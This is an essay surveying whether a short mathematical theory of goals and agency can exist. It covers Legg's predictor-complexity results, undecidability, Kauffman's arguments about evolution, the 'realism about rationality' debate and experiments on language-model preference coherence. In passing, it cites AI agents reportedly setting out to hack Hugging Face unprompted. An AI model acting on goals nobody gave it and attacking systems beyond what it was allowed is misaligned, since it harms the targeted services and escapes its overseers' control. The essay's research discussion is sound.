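The digits alternate forever, and the predictor gets every one wrong. We could add a rule that looks for alternating digits, but the improved predictor would fail on some other sequence. Random guesses don't solve the problem, because the sequence can always continue with the digit that the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor is right at most half the time on average.

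A program for the defeating sequence needs only the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is hardly greater than the predictor's. Suppose the instruction takes 50 bits, and some predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to 10,000 bits. The sequence that defeats it must have a complexity above 10,000 bits, so the predictor's complexity must be above 9,950. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity n must have a complexity of at least about n.

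A complex sequence doesn't always need a complex predictor. A very short program can learn any repeating pattern, even if the repeated block is a million random digits long, because it can copy the block from earlier in the sequence. The extra length of a more complex predictor is for information that it can't get by observing the sequence.

Legg describes a predictor that makes this information explicit. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and follows one whose output matches the digits so far. It uses a number h, the count of those programs that produce digits forever, to determine how long to wait for the others. The method is short, so the roughly n bits of h make up nearly all of the predictor's length. This resembles the way physics separates a universal form from a measured constant, except that no general method can find h.

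### Where proof runs out

Legg also shows that beyond some n, nobody can prove that a predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. Suppose we have a set of axioms that proves only true statements, and a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor learns every sequence up to complexity 2,000. Say the program takes 900 bits, plus about 20 bits to specify n. If it found a predictor, those roughly 920 bits would completely describe that predictor. But with the same 50-bit instruction as before, the predictor's complexity must be above 1,950 bits. So the search can never succeed, and no such proof exists.

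Legg puts the limit on n "in the order of 1000" bits for reasonable axioms. That is about 125 characters of plain text, so the limit applies to predictors that learn everything a very short program can generate.

An agent that learns from rewards faces the same limits, because it has to predict which actions will bring rewards. Legg concludes that any very powerful agent of this kind that a computer can run must be complex, and that nobody can discover extremely powerful ones by mathematics alone. At some point, researchers would have to develop very general methods mainly by experiment.

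### One short predictor for practical sequences

Lemma 6.2 of the same paper greatly weakens this conclusion. It describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence a computer can generate in a reasonable time.

After seeing n digits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It keeps the programs whose output matches those n digits and continues for at least one more, then copies the next digit from whichever comes first in a fixed order. Suppose some program generates the sequence and, from some point on, always reaches the nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps. Once n is large enough, the predictor always keeps that program. Only finitely many programs come before it in the order, and each either disagrees with the sequence at some digit or generates it too. So the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

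The limit of 2^n steps allows about 10^90 steps for the 300th digit, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the predictor fails to learn a sequence, every program that generates it must exceed this limit again and again, so in practice nobody could keep generating it. Legg traces the need for complex predictors to these sequences, and acknowledges that without them the problem becomes trivial for a predictor with unlimited time.

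The short predictor may need about 2^102 steps, or 5 × 10^30, to predict the 51st digit. A faster predictor would have to miss some practical sequences. If it spends one second on each guess, a program can run it and output the opposite digit in barely more than a second, generating a sequence on which the predictor is always wrong. A predictor can therefore become more general without becoming longer, but only by using more computing time.

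### Short theories and short programs

Legg extends his argument from programs to theories by treating a constructive theory of prediction as, in effect, a description of a program that predicts. This is reasonable if the goal is to build a predictor from the theory. But a theory of agents doesn't have to specify how to build one. Newton's laws are short and apply to the Milky Way, even though a list of the positions and velocities of its stars would be very long.

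Legg's theorem is itself a short theory of this kind. It covers every computable predictor, its proof takes a few sentences, and it fits on one line:

complexity of the predictor ≥ n − c

Here n is the complexity up to which the predictor learns everything, and c is a constant. The theorem doesn't rule out other equally short laws about agents.

A short program also doesn't guarantee a short theory. Legg's predictor takes a few lines to describe, but one would have to run an impossible number of programs or find a shortcut to learn what it will predict after 300 digits.

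The theorem does affect how useful a theory of goals would be. A planet's motion around the sun depends on a few measured numbers. If an agent's program is necessarily long, a short general law would need millions of measured numbers before we could use it to predict what that agent will do. The law would still be simple, but much less useful than Newton's.

### Can a program detect every goal?

Computer scientists have a broader impossibility result. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to any behaviour that some programs have and others don't.

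Suppose, in the trolley example, that a procedure could always determine correctly whether a control program would bring the trolley back to its mark. Take any program, X, and write a controller that runs X, leaves the trolley alone until X finishes, and then brings it back. This controller succeeds if and only if X stops, so the procedure could also determine whether X stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

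So even someone who can read an agent's entire program has no general method for finding out which outcomes it will bring about. This does not by itself rule out a simple theory that defines goals by outcomes, because some systems that follow very simple laws of motion are unpredictable in the same way.

### A ball that computes

*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) distinguishes this property from ordinary chaos. Suppose a point's position is 0.2718…, and at each step we multiply it by ten and drop the whole number. The position becomes 0.718…, then 0.18…. The system is chaotic because a small error in the starting position soon ruins the forecast. But anyone who knows all the digits can find the position after a million steps by reading the digits after the millionth decimal place.

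Moore changed the rule so that each step also rewrites a few digits near the decimal point, then shifts the digits left or right depending on what they were. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on its endless tape in the same way. With this rule, no procedure can determine for every starting point whether it will ever reach a certain region, even if the digits are known exactly. A point that hasn't reached the region after a million steps might still reach it later.

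Moore also showed how to build such a system from a single particle that bounces between mirrors. Curved mirrors spread or narrow the range of possible paths, which shifts the digits of the particle's position. The system needs only finitely many mirrors, and smooth forces can replace them. No general procedure can determine even whether the motion is chaotic.

Moore's particle moves in three dimensions, and it was unclear whether two would be enough. Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, prove that they are, using one ball on a flat table with fixed walls. Nobody could build the table, because some of its walls have infinitely many tiny ripples. The law of motion is very simple, since the ball travels in a straight line and bounces off each wall at the angle at which it arrived, but no procedure can determine in general whether its path will ever repeat.

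A very short law can therefore produce undecidable behaviour. Physicists use the concept of chaos although they have no test for it that works in every case, and biologists could use a concept of goals in the same way. Similarly, physicists proved in 2015 that no procedure can determine for every material whether it has a spectral gap, a minimum energy needed to raise it from its lowest-energy state. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) points out that theorists might still calculate the gap for copper.

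All these results also depend on something infinite, such as an endless tape or a position with endless digits. A real controller has finite memory, so one could in principle check every state it can be in. In practice this doesn't help much, because a single kilobyte has about 10^2466 possible states.

### The uses of a screwdriver

A different argument starts from evolution. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that nobody can write equations of motion for the evolution of life. Such equations would be *entailing laws*, meaning laws that let us deduce what happens next from the present state.

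Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, illustrates the method of physics with seven billiard balls. Each ball has two numbers for its position and two for its velocity, so 28 numbers describe the state. The edges of the table determine which positions are possible. A physicist who knows all this can write down the equations and solve them. Before the calculation starts, the physicist needs a list of the relevant variables and their possible values, which physicists call the *phase space*.

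The argument of Longo and colleagues then runs roughly as follows:

1. In evolution, the relevant variables include the functions of an organism's parts, because selection favours organisms whose parts do something useful.
2. Old parts keep acquiring new functions, and nobody can list these in advance.
3. So nobody can state the phase space in advance, or write equations for how life moves through it.
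4. Nobody can state an organism's niche in advance either. The niche plays the part of the table's edges, so even someone who had the equations couldn't solve them.
5. Therefore no law entails the evolution of life.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Kauffman supports with the example of a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Someone could also tie it to a stick to spear fish, then rent out the spear for 5 per cent of the catch. These uses have no definite number and no natural order, so Kauffman concludes that no algorithm can list them all. The same is true of the uses of a cell's parts, and selection can preserve a new use if it helps the cell survive.

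Longo and colleagues replace causation in evolution with *enablement*. For example, swim bladders probably evolved from the lungs of early fish. Once swim bladders existed, a species of bacterium could evolve to live in them. The swim bladder made this possible but didn't cause it, and selection didn't produce the swim bladder to house bacteria.

### Does the argument rule out equations?

The argument is convincing that new biological functions are hard to foresee. It is hard to imagine a biologist working out every later use of lungs after seeing only the first ones. But the difficulty of listing functions doesn't imply the much stronger conclusion that no law entails evolution.

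A computer simulation of evolution is a counterexample to that inference. The programmer fixes the set of possible states of the computer's memory and the rule for getting from one state to the next. Once the program has its random numbers, the rule determines everything that happens. Yet simulated organisms can find uses for their parts that the programmer never thought of and might not have been able to list. So there can be an entailing law for the memory even if nobody has one for the functions of the organisms' parts.

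Longo and colleagues could reply that life differs from a simulation because mutations can be quantum events, and no law determines the outcome of an individual quantum event. But quantum mechanics still gives the probability of each outcome, and Kauffman accepts that it determines which outcomes are possible. A better reply is that a description of every atom would leave out what biologists want to explain, because it would have no variable for "wing" or "heart". That may be true, but then the argument covers only laws stated in terms of functions, and the claim that no law of any kind entails evolution needs a separate defence.

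Kauffman and Roli (2024) go further, concluding that no mathematics based on set theory, which is nearly all mathematics, can be used to deduce the future of evolution. They argue that nobody can deduce from an engine block's use as a paperweight that it could also crack a coconut. In set theory, two sets are equal if they have the same members, but nobody can check this for the uses of an engine block and the uses of a screwdriver.

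Even if no program can list the uses of a screwdriver, it seems to be a mistake to conclude that they don't form a set. No program can list all the programs that run forever either, but they form a well-defined set, and mathematicians prove theorems about it. If the uses of a screwdriver don't form a set, the reason must be that "use" is too vague, and a more precise definition might fix that.

Kauffman and Roli also provide an example of what mathematics can do without a list. They describe an equation for how the number of kinds of molecule grows as existing kinds combine. Each group of i kinds produces a new one with probability αⁱ, where α is between 0 and 1. If there are M kinds now, the expected number at the next step works out as

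M + (1 + α)^M − 1

With α = 0.1 and 10 kinds of molecule at the start, the numbers are about 10, 12, 14, 16, 20, 26, 36, 67 and 670, then more than 10^27. The equation predicts a long period of slow growth followed by an explosion, but it doesn't identify any of the new molecules. Kauffman and Roli apply it to chemistry before life began, and Kauffman and others have also used it for technology, where new uses are just as hard to list. The Price equation also applies to traits that nobody has thought of yet.

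Kauffman allows for laws like these, which he calls "formal cause laws" because they don't depend on what the parts are made of. One example comes from the theory of random networks. If we keep joining randomly chosen pairs of 1,000 buttons with thread, the clusters stay small until there are about 500 threads, and then a very large one forms quickly. *Biocosmology* (2022) also makes a milder claim, that biologists can't write deterministic equations of motion for the growth of biological complexity. A compact theory of goals could consist entirely of laws that this claim allows.

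### A philosophical reply

Philosophers have discussed this ambitious argument less than one might expect. In *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, van der Merwe (2023) offers what he calls the first thorough critique of Kauffman's wider theory. He grants its premises and asks whether the conclusions are consistent with one another.

According to Van der Merwe, the theory needs several philosophical commitments that Kauffman doesn't adequately defend. For example, it treats functions as real features of the world because successful biological theories refer to them, an inference some philosophers of science would reject. It also implies that wholes can cause their parts to exist, since Kauffman explains that hearts exist because organisms need them. And it seems to treat unrealised possibilities as real, since Kauffman claims that life expands into them.

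Van der Merwe finds the first commitment fairly easy to defend and the other two much harder. His critique is a problem for anyone who wants a complete philosophy of life from Kauffman. It is less relevant to the narrower question of whether someone can write equations for evolution, because he deliberately does not address the premises.

### Is agency beyond formal description?

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, apply a similar argument to individual organisms. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to pick out what matters in its surroundings, a process they call *relevance realization*. The surroundings alone don't determine what matters. To a paramecium, which is a single cell, water is like syrup and has to be drilled through, while a porpoise in the same water is hardly affected by the stickiness and needs a streamlined body.

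Jaeger and colleagues' main argument is a regress. An algorithm needs a defined problem, with a goal, a set of possible actions and a list of features to consider. The features that might matter to an organism have no common property and no complete list, so something has to select the relevant ones. If another algorithm does this, it needs a defined problem of its own, and so on without end. Since organisms do pick out what matters, they conclude that the process isn't an algorithm and that nobody can fully formalise it.

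However, one of their examples suggests how the regress can stop. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison because its ancestors survived by doing so. Jaeger and colleagues call this an "evolved automatism" and count it as a basic case of relevance realization. The bacterium doesn't have to work out that sugar matters, because natural selection has built that into it. A designer or a training process could build a similar starting point into a machine. The regress means that an algorithm can't choose all of its own starting assumptions, but this limit applies to bacteria too.

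They also draw on the biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that computation can never completely capture a system whose parts produce one another. In a cell, for example, enzymes help make the other parts, which help make the enzymes. Jaeger and colleagues accept that simulations can approximate such systems, and they say their account is compatible with the known laws of physics. This makes it hard to see what a good enough simulation would get wrong about an organism's behaviour.

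Some who argue that no simple theory exists compare their conclusion with Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some questions open. The comparison gives more support to the view that a simple theory is possible. The usual axioms of arithmetic fit on half a page, and mathematicians have derived an enormous amount from them, so a theory of goals that was equally short and equally incomplete would be a great success.

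Much of the dispute is about whether agency is computation, but a theory of goals doesn't have to settle that. Differential equations describe a planet's path even though the planet doesn't solve them. Similarly, a mathematical theory could describe an organism that runs no algorithm.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that algorithms can't set their own goals, because people supply their instructions, data and objectives. Organisms maintain themselves, so they have at least the goal of staying alive. Jaeger predicts that language models will never set their own goals. But AI agents have set about hacking Hugging Face, a goal no human gave them. Jaeger could answer that the goal still came indirectly from their training. But by that standard an animal's goals come from natural selection, so an outside origin can't distinguish algorithms from organisms.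 Self-maintenance is a real difference, but Jaeger doesn't show that a system without it must behave differently.

### Must a theory predict which goals arise?

Even if Longo and colleagues are right about evolution, their argument doesn't affect most of what a theory of goals has to do. They accept that an existing heart can have a physical explanation and a definable function, and neither requires a list of future organs. The forward and inverse problems also start from an existing system.

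Mechanics predicts how a machine will move once someone has described it, but not which machines people will invent, and nobody counts this as a failure. A theory of goals could likewise predict how a system will behave once its goal has been described, but not which goals systems will have. It would be less complete than physics in one respect, because the list of goals, unlike the list of forces, might never end.

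Some people, especially those who train AI agents, need to know which goals will arise. Their case is more favourable than evolution because they can state the phase space in advance. It consists of the network's adjustable numbers, and the training procedure determines how they change. Rice's theorem rules out a method that identifies the behaviour of every possible program, but not one that works for the programs that training usually produces.

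In biology, a theory can also predict goals conditionally. If Kauffman is right, nobody studying the scales of early dinosaurs could have listed flight among their future uses. But even then, a biologist could have used Hamilton's formula to predict the share of sons among the offspring of any wasps whose young mated where they hatched.

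## Is agency more like momentum or like evolutionary fitness?

None of the impossibility arguments rules out a short theory of goals, but such a theory could still be much less exact than mechanics. AI safety researchers have argued about this since September 2018, when Richard Ngo published "Realism about rationality" on LessWrong. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page that maps the debate, notes that the participants don't even agree on what the disagreement is.

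### Two kinds of useful quantity

Ngo's essay compares momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity. If a 2-kilogram trolley moving at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 1-kilogram trolley and sticks to it, the pair moves off at 2 metres per second, because the total momentum stays at 6. It doesn't matter what the trolleys are made of.

Fitness is as important to biology as momentum is to physics, but biologists can't write a simple equation for a hare's fitness in terms of more basic traits. A thick coat helps in a cold winter but hinders in a hot summer, and its effect also depends on the local foxes and the length of the hare's legs. Ngo thought a full account of the hare's fitness would require describing its whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

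Ngo used the term "realism about rationality" for the belief that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. People who hold it tend to expect a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, an ideal decision theory, and a single correct degree of confidence for any given evidence. Ngo doubted all this because human minds, animal minds and neural networks are messy. He granted that people cope with many situations they did not evolve for, which suggests something general. But animals can also thrive in new environments, and their fitness is still hard to write down. He didn't count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence, for the same reason that he wouldn't call physics a simple theory of biology.

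Ngo's essay relies mostly on the analogy because he meant to explain his view, not prove it. In 2020 he endorsed a different summary, that people disagree about how much the limiting case of unlimited intelligence can tell us about the AI systems that worry them. AIXI gives some support to his doubts, since nobody can calculate how far a real agent departs from it.

### Fitness has mathematics too

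Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that rationality is probably closer to fitness than to momentum, but didn't think this counted against studying it. Biologists can't calculate a hare's fitness, yet they have a theory of evolution that relies on the concept. Its models often make unrealistic assumptions, such as random mating and generations that never overlap. Demski expected theories of agency to be similar. He pointed out that even AIXI depends on a choice of programming language, and that any theory that accounts for computing time will have to depend on the hardware.

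Hamilton's work on wasps supports Demski. Hamilton could not have written down a wasp's fitness, but to predict the share of sons, he only had to know how fitness changes with that one trait when everything else stays the same. Exact predictions can therefore come from a quantity that nobody can calculate in full. Momentum alone doesn't determine a trolley's path either. The path also depends on forces, and some of these, such as friction in a worn bearing, are messy too.

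Demski suggested that a better contrast would be between momentum and the bystander effect, people's tendency to help less when others are present. Another commenter raised the possibility that theories of rationality could be only about as precise as explanations of why the Industrial Revolution began in England. Demski agreed that this would be a serious problem for the research, but he didn't believe it was true.

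### Precise enough to build on

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked whether a theory of rationality could ever be precise enough to support further theories and machines built on it. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the machine code underneath. Other programmers can then rely on that program, and so on up to a search engine. This works only if each level is extremely reliable. If ten levels depend on one another and each holds 90 per cent of the time, all ten hold only 35 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent each, the figure is 99 per cent.

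Shah expected any theory of rationality to be too imprecise for this. An imprecise theory can still support conclusions close to it, as when evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. *Something like realism about rationality* breaks his argument into three premises:

1. It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Real advanced AI systems are at least two levels above any mathematical theory of rationality.
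3. Such theories will always be imprecise.

The wiki page also considers a fourth premise, that even a precise theory may be hard to apply to AI systems that nobody designed with it. This seems to be a serious obstacle now, because developers don't use a theory of agency to design language models.

Demski answered the third premise by citing kin selection, a theory biologists built on the concept of fitness that explains why animals help their relatives. He also argued that people can reach high confidence without precise predictions. For example, an engineer can make a computer system secure without an exact model of the attackers by relying on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah replied that those assumptions have to be about the system actually being built, and that an imprecise theory of rationality would not give much confidence in them.

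A compact theory could exist and still not meet Shah's standard. Darwin's theory explained a great deal before anyone used it to make anything. But the standard is fair for a theory meant to be comparable to differential equations, because engineers have used those to build things for three centuries.

### The rocket analogy

In "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a fictional dialogue published by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for finding the mathematics first. The dialogue is set in a world with aeroplanes but without calculus or Newton's theory of gravity. Beth, a researcher, worries that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the moon. Alfonso suggests pointing the nose at the moon and steering on the way.

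Beth's institute is working on how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Newton's theory gives the answer. A falling object drops about 4.9 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 metres over 7.9 kilometres. Without air resistance, a cannonball fired horizontally at 7.9 kilometres per second would therefore never get closer to the ground. Alfonso objects that nobody will launch a spacecraft from a cannon. Beth agrees, but argues that anyone able to plot a course to the moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

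The puzzles stand for real research. Beth calls the cannonball problem "tiling positions", which echoes the problem of an agent that wants to approve a successor like itself but faces an obstacle from Löb's theorem. Her "logical undiscreteness" problem, which is about calculating positions from changing accelerations by adding up tiny steps, is calculus in disguise. Its name echoes the research on logical uncertainty that produced logical induction.

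Beth's best argument is that exact descriptions help people find mistakes. Someone with a vague plan can answer every objection with "my rocket won't do that", but if they describe a simplified rocket exactly, others can work out where it would go and show them the error. This is a good reason to study simplified agents even if there is no grand theory to find.

The analogy is much weaker as evidence that such a theory exists. Readers know that Newton succeeded, so they know that Beth is looking for something real. Someone with only a hunch that cooling drinks and swinging pendulums have something in common can't tell whether it will lead to differential equations, to several unrelated theories, or to nothing. Beth admits that it is hard to know in advance which questions matter.

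Newton also had measurements. Gravity that weakened with the cube of the distance would be just as consistent mathematically, but Kepler's findings about the planets ruled it out. Agent foundations has had few measurements of this kind. Even with Newton's theory, people needed better fuels and heat-resistant materials before they could reach the moon.

### Ngo changes his mind

Ngo has since written that he changed his position "dramatically" and now holds a view very close to the one he had criticised. He thinks people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. He also endorsed another commenter's description of a rich field that includes Turing's work on computation, Chomsky's on syntax and Darwin's on evolution. Ngo would call this field the study of intelligent agency and add game theory as a central example.

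When asked whether he had written up his reasons, Ngo linked to another piece as the closest thing he had, and to a second on why the division of AI research into "alignment" and "capabilities" is better understood as one between science and engineering. In his comments he states the new view more than he argues for it, so his change of mind is not strong evidence by itself.

Ngo's later work on a "scale-free" theory of agency makes his aim clearer. He wants a theory that describes the parts of a mind, a whole person and an organisation in the same terms, with larger agents made up of smaller ones that cooperate and compete. Expected utility theory can't do this as it stands. When Alice and Bob traded bread and fish, each of them had a utility function, but the market they formed did not. Ngo has identified a real gap, but he is still far from an equation that fills it.

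### Do language models' choices fit a utility function?

When Ngo wrote his essay, the debate had little data. Researchers can now ask trained AI systems thousands of questions to test one prediction of the coherence arguments, that more capable systems come closer to maximising expected utility. In this research, a "preference" means only a tendency to choose one thing over another.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, then fitted two numbers to each outcome, an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

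P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ converts its input into a probability using the bell curve. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's, and each utility has a variance of 1/2, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better, and their preferences were less often circular. The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes. A model that answered by tossing a coin would have them in a quarter of sets, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

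This is a real regularity, and it goes in the direction the coherence arguments predict. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and about a thousand numbers summarise a model's choices among them. But these numbers are different for each model, and the theory doesn't predict any of them. In this respect the result looks more like fitness than momentum.

Some of the fit is also automatic. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a model forced to answer with a single token (a word or part of one) follows a standard economic formula exactly. The network gives the answers A and B scores a and b, and chooses A over B with probability

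e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Economists use the same formula with utilities in place of the scores. A utility function therefore always fits the answers to any one question. The finding is informative only if an outcome keeps roughly the same score when the alternative or the wording changes. Buchanan and Foster found that all their models preferred more to less and made highly transitive choices, but they distinguish these properties from being unaffected by economically irrelevant features.

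A striking result in *Utility Engineering* depended heavily on how the question was worded. From GPT-4o's choices about saving people from terminal illness, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A LessWrong commenter reran the experiment with the paper's code and got 6.2 American lives. When the commenter spelled out that the people in the other option would die, the ratio dropped to 1.7.

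One possible reason is that the original question was which state of the world the model prefers, so the model may treat the options as pieces of news. News that an American has recovered from malaria, for instance, is also evidence that malaria has reached America. The paper's first author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world. But he agreed that the models have no single utility function, and reported that the exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering.

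Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran a stricter test using prices. If a model estimates that someone would pay £12 for a lamp and £8 for a clock, it should also estimate that they would pay £4 to swap the clock for the lamp. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. But the models were estimating another person's preferences, so the inconsistency may come from how they estimate rather than from any goals of their own.

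### Choices with consequences

In most of these experiments, the model's choice has no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, with the pairs drawn from a set of 200 questions. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles.

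Part of this trend came from models that tended to pick an option because of its position. If the options are in random order, a model that always picks the first one produces cycles as often as a coin flip would. Leaving out the six most biased models weakened the correlation to −0.60, and the rank correlation to −0.43, which could be chance with so few models. In another experiment, with professional tasks, the same correction left a correlation of only −0.25. Wang and colleagues prefer the uncorrected figures because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe behaviour, but we can learn little about whether a system's goals conflict from its habit of picking the first option.

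The same study found preferences that nobody seems to have trained for. Given a shorter and a longer version of a task, models chose the shorter one more often when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, even with the same length of output. This gap was larger in more capable models. The models also tended to avoid work from the real estate sector. A theory of where goals come from should predict such preferences, but researchers found these only by testing the models.

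### Do the utilities carry over?

An engineer can measure a spring's stiffness by hanging a weight on it, then use that number to predict how fast the spring will bounce. If utilities are like stiffness, a utility measured in one kind of situation should predict behaviour in another.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices, which predicted 94 per cent of the choices they had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the prize:

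| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to work hard against no plea | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is no better than chance. The second shows that the models could have done better, and the third shows that stating a consequence in the prompt can affect the quality of their work. The models may have treated the funding as unlikely to happen, or they may put equal effort into any acceptable outcome. Either way, the utilities did not carry over from one setting to another as a spring's stiffness does.

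Results are better within a single kind of decision. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied medical diagnosis. Choices depend on beliefs as well as goals, so the researchers separately asked each model for the probability that a patient had the disease, then found the penalties that best explained its decisions. For example, a model that treats a missed disease as four times as bad as a false alarm, and has to decide one way or the other, should diagnose the disease whenever the probability is above 1/5.

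The models were largely but not perfectly consistent, and the fitted costs helped predict how much an intervention would improve their decisions. But all the models struggled to describe the trade-off they were making, or to adopt a different one when asked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sensibly recommends using this kind of test to diagnose a particular trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function, because the results depend on the prompt, the model's version and the subject.

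### Are the mistakes systematic?

A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would keep making the same kind of mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore asked models the same questions many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and a model answers four times:

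| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 16, 10, 16 | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The experiments used science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. Errors were more random, or incoherent, on questions that took more reasoning. They were also more random when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on the same question, although its accuracy was about the same.

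Model size had a mixed effect on how systematic errors were. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were, if anything, more random, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so the networks seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

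Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the experiments don't justify conclusions about future systems, and that this technical sense of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one. For example, if a model's bias² falls from 8 to 0.5 and its variance from 2 to 0.5, its total error falls by 90 per cent and its answers scatter much less, but its error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Most people would say that the model had become more coherent.

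*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a hypothesis unrelated to the models could explain the results equally well. The link between incoherence and longer reasoning is hard to interpret. Longer reasoning might make a model's answers more random, but a model might also reason longer because it has no clear answer. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in most of them, which suggests that length itself isn't the problem.

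These tasks were also unlikely to reveal a wrong goal. Each had a well-defined target, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training objectives matched what people wanted from them. They acknowledge that if the objective were badly chosen, most of the error could become systematic as models improve.

There is also a theoretical argument for expecting incoherence. Systems that exactly optimise a fixed quantity have "measure zero" among all possible dynamical systems, which means that a system picked at random would almost never be one. But this is weak evidence about the systems developers build, because developers don't pick them at random. Engineers can build aircraft even though almost no random arrangement of metal would fly.

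Their point about accumulating errors is stronger. Random mistakes add up over a long task unless something corrects them. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance as expected, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again. The latest agents complete about half of their sixteen-hour software tasks. If such a task had 960 one-minute steps and any uncorrected mistake ruined it, an agent would have to get each step right more than 99.9 per cent of the time to succeed that often. That requires either very few mistakes or an ability to notice and fix them, and that ability would be a form of goal-directedness.

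### Similar models, different animals

The evidence on coherence comes almost entirely from language models, which learn from much of the same text, whereas physicists can test a law of springs on materials as different as steel and rubber. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models are more alike, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause. If so, 23 models are much weaker evidence for a general law than 23 unrelated systems would be, and their growing consistency could come from how networks learn from human writing.

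More capable language models seem to make more consistent choices, but comparisons across different kinds of system don't show the same trend. In a survey reported by Hägele and colleagues, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. The rankings were subjective, and people may know more about a famous person's contradictions than about an ant's. But the research on animal choices that Bales cites also suggests that humans choose less consistently than other animals.
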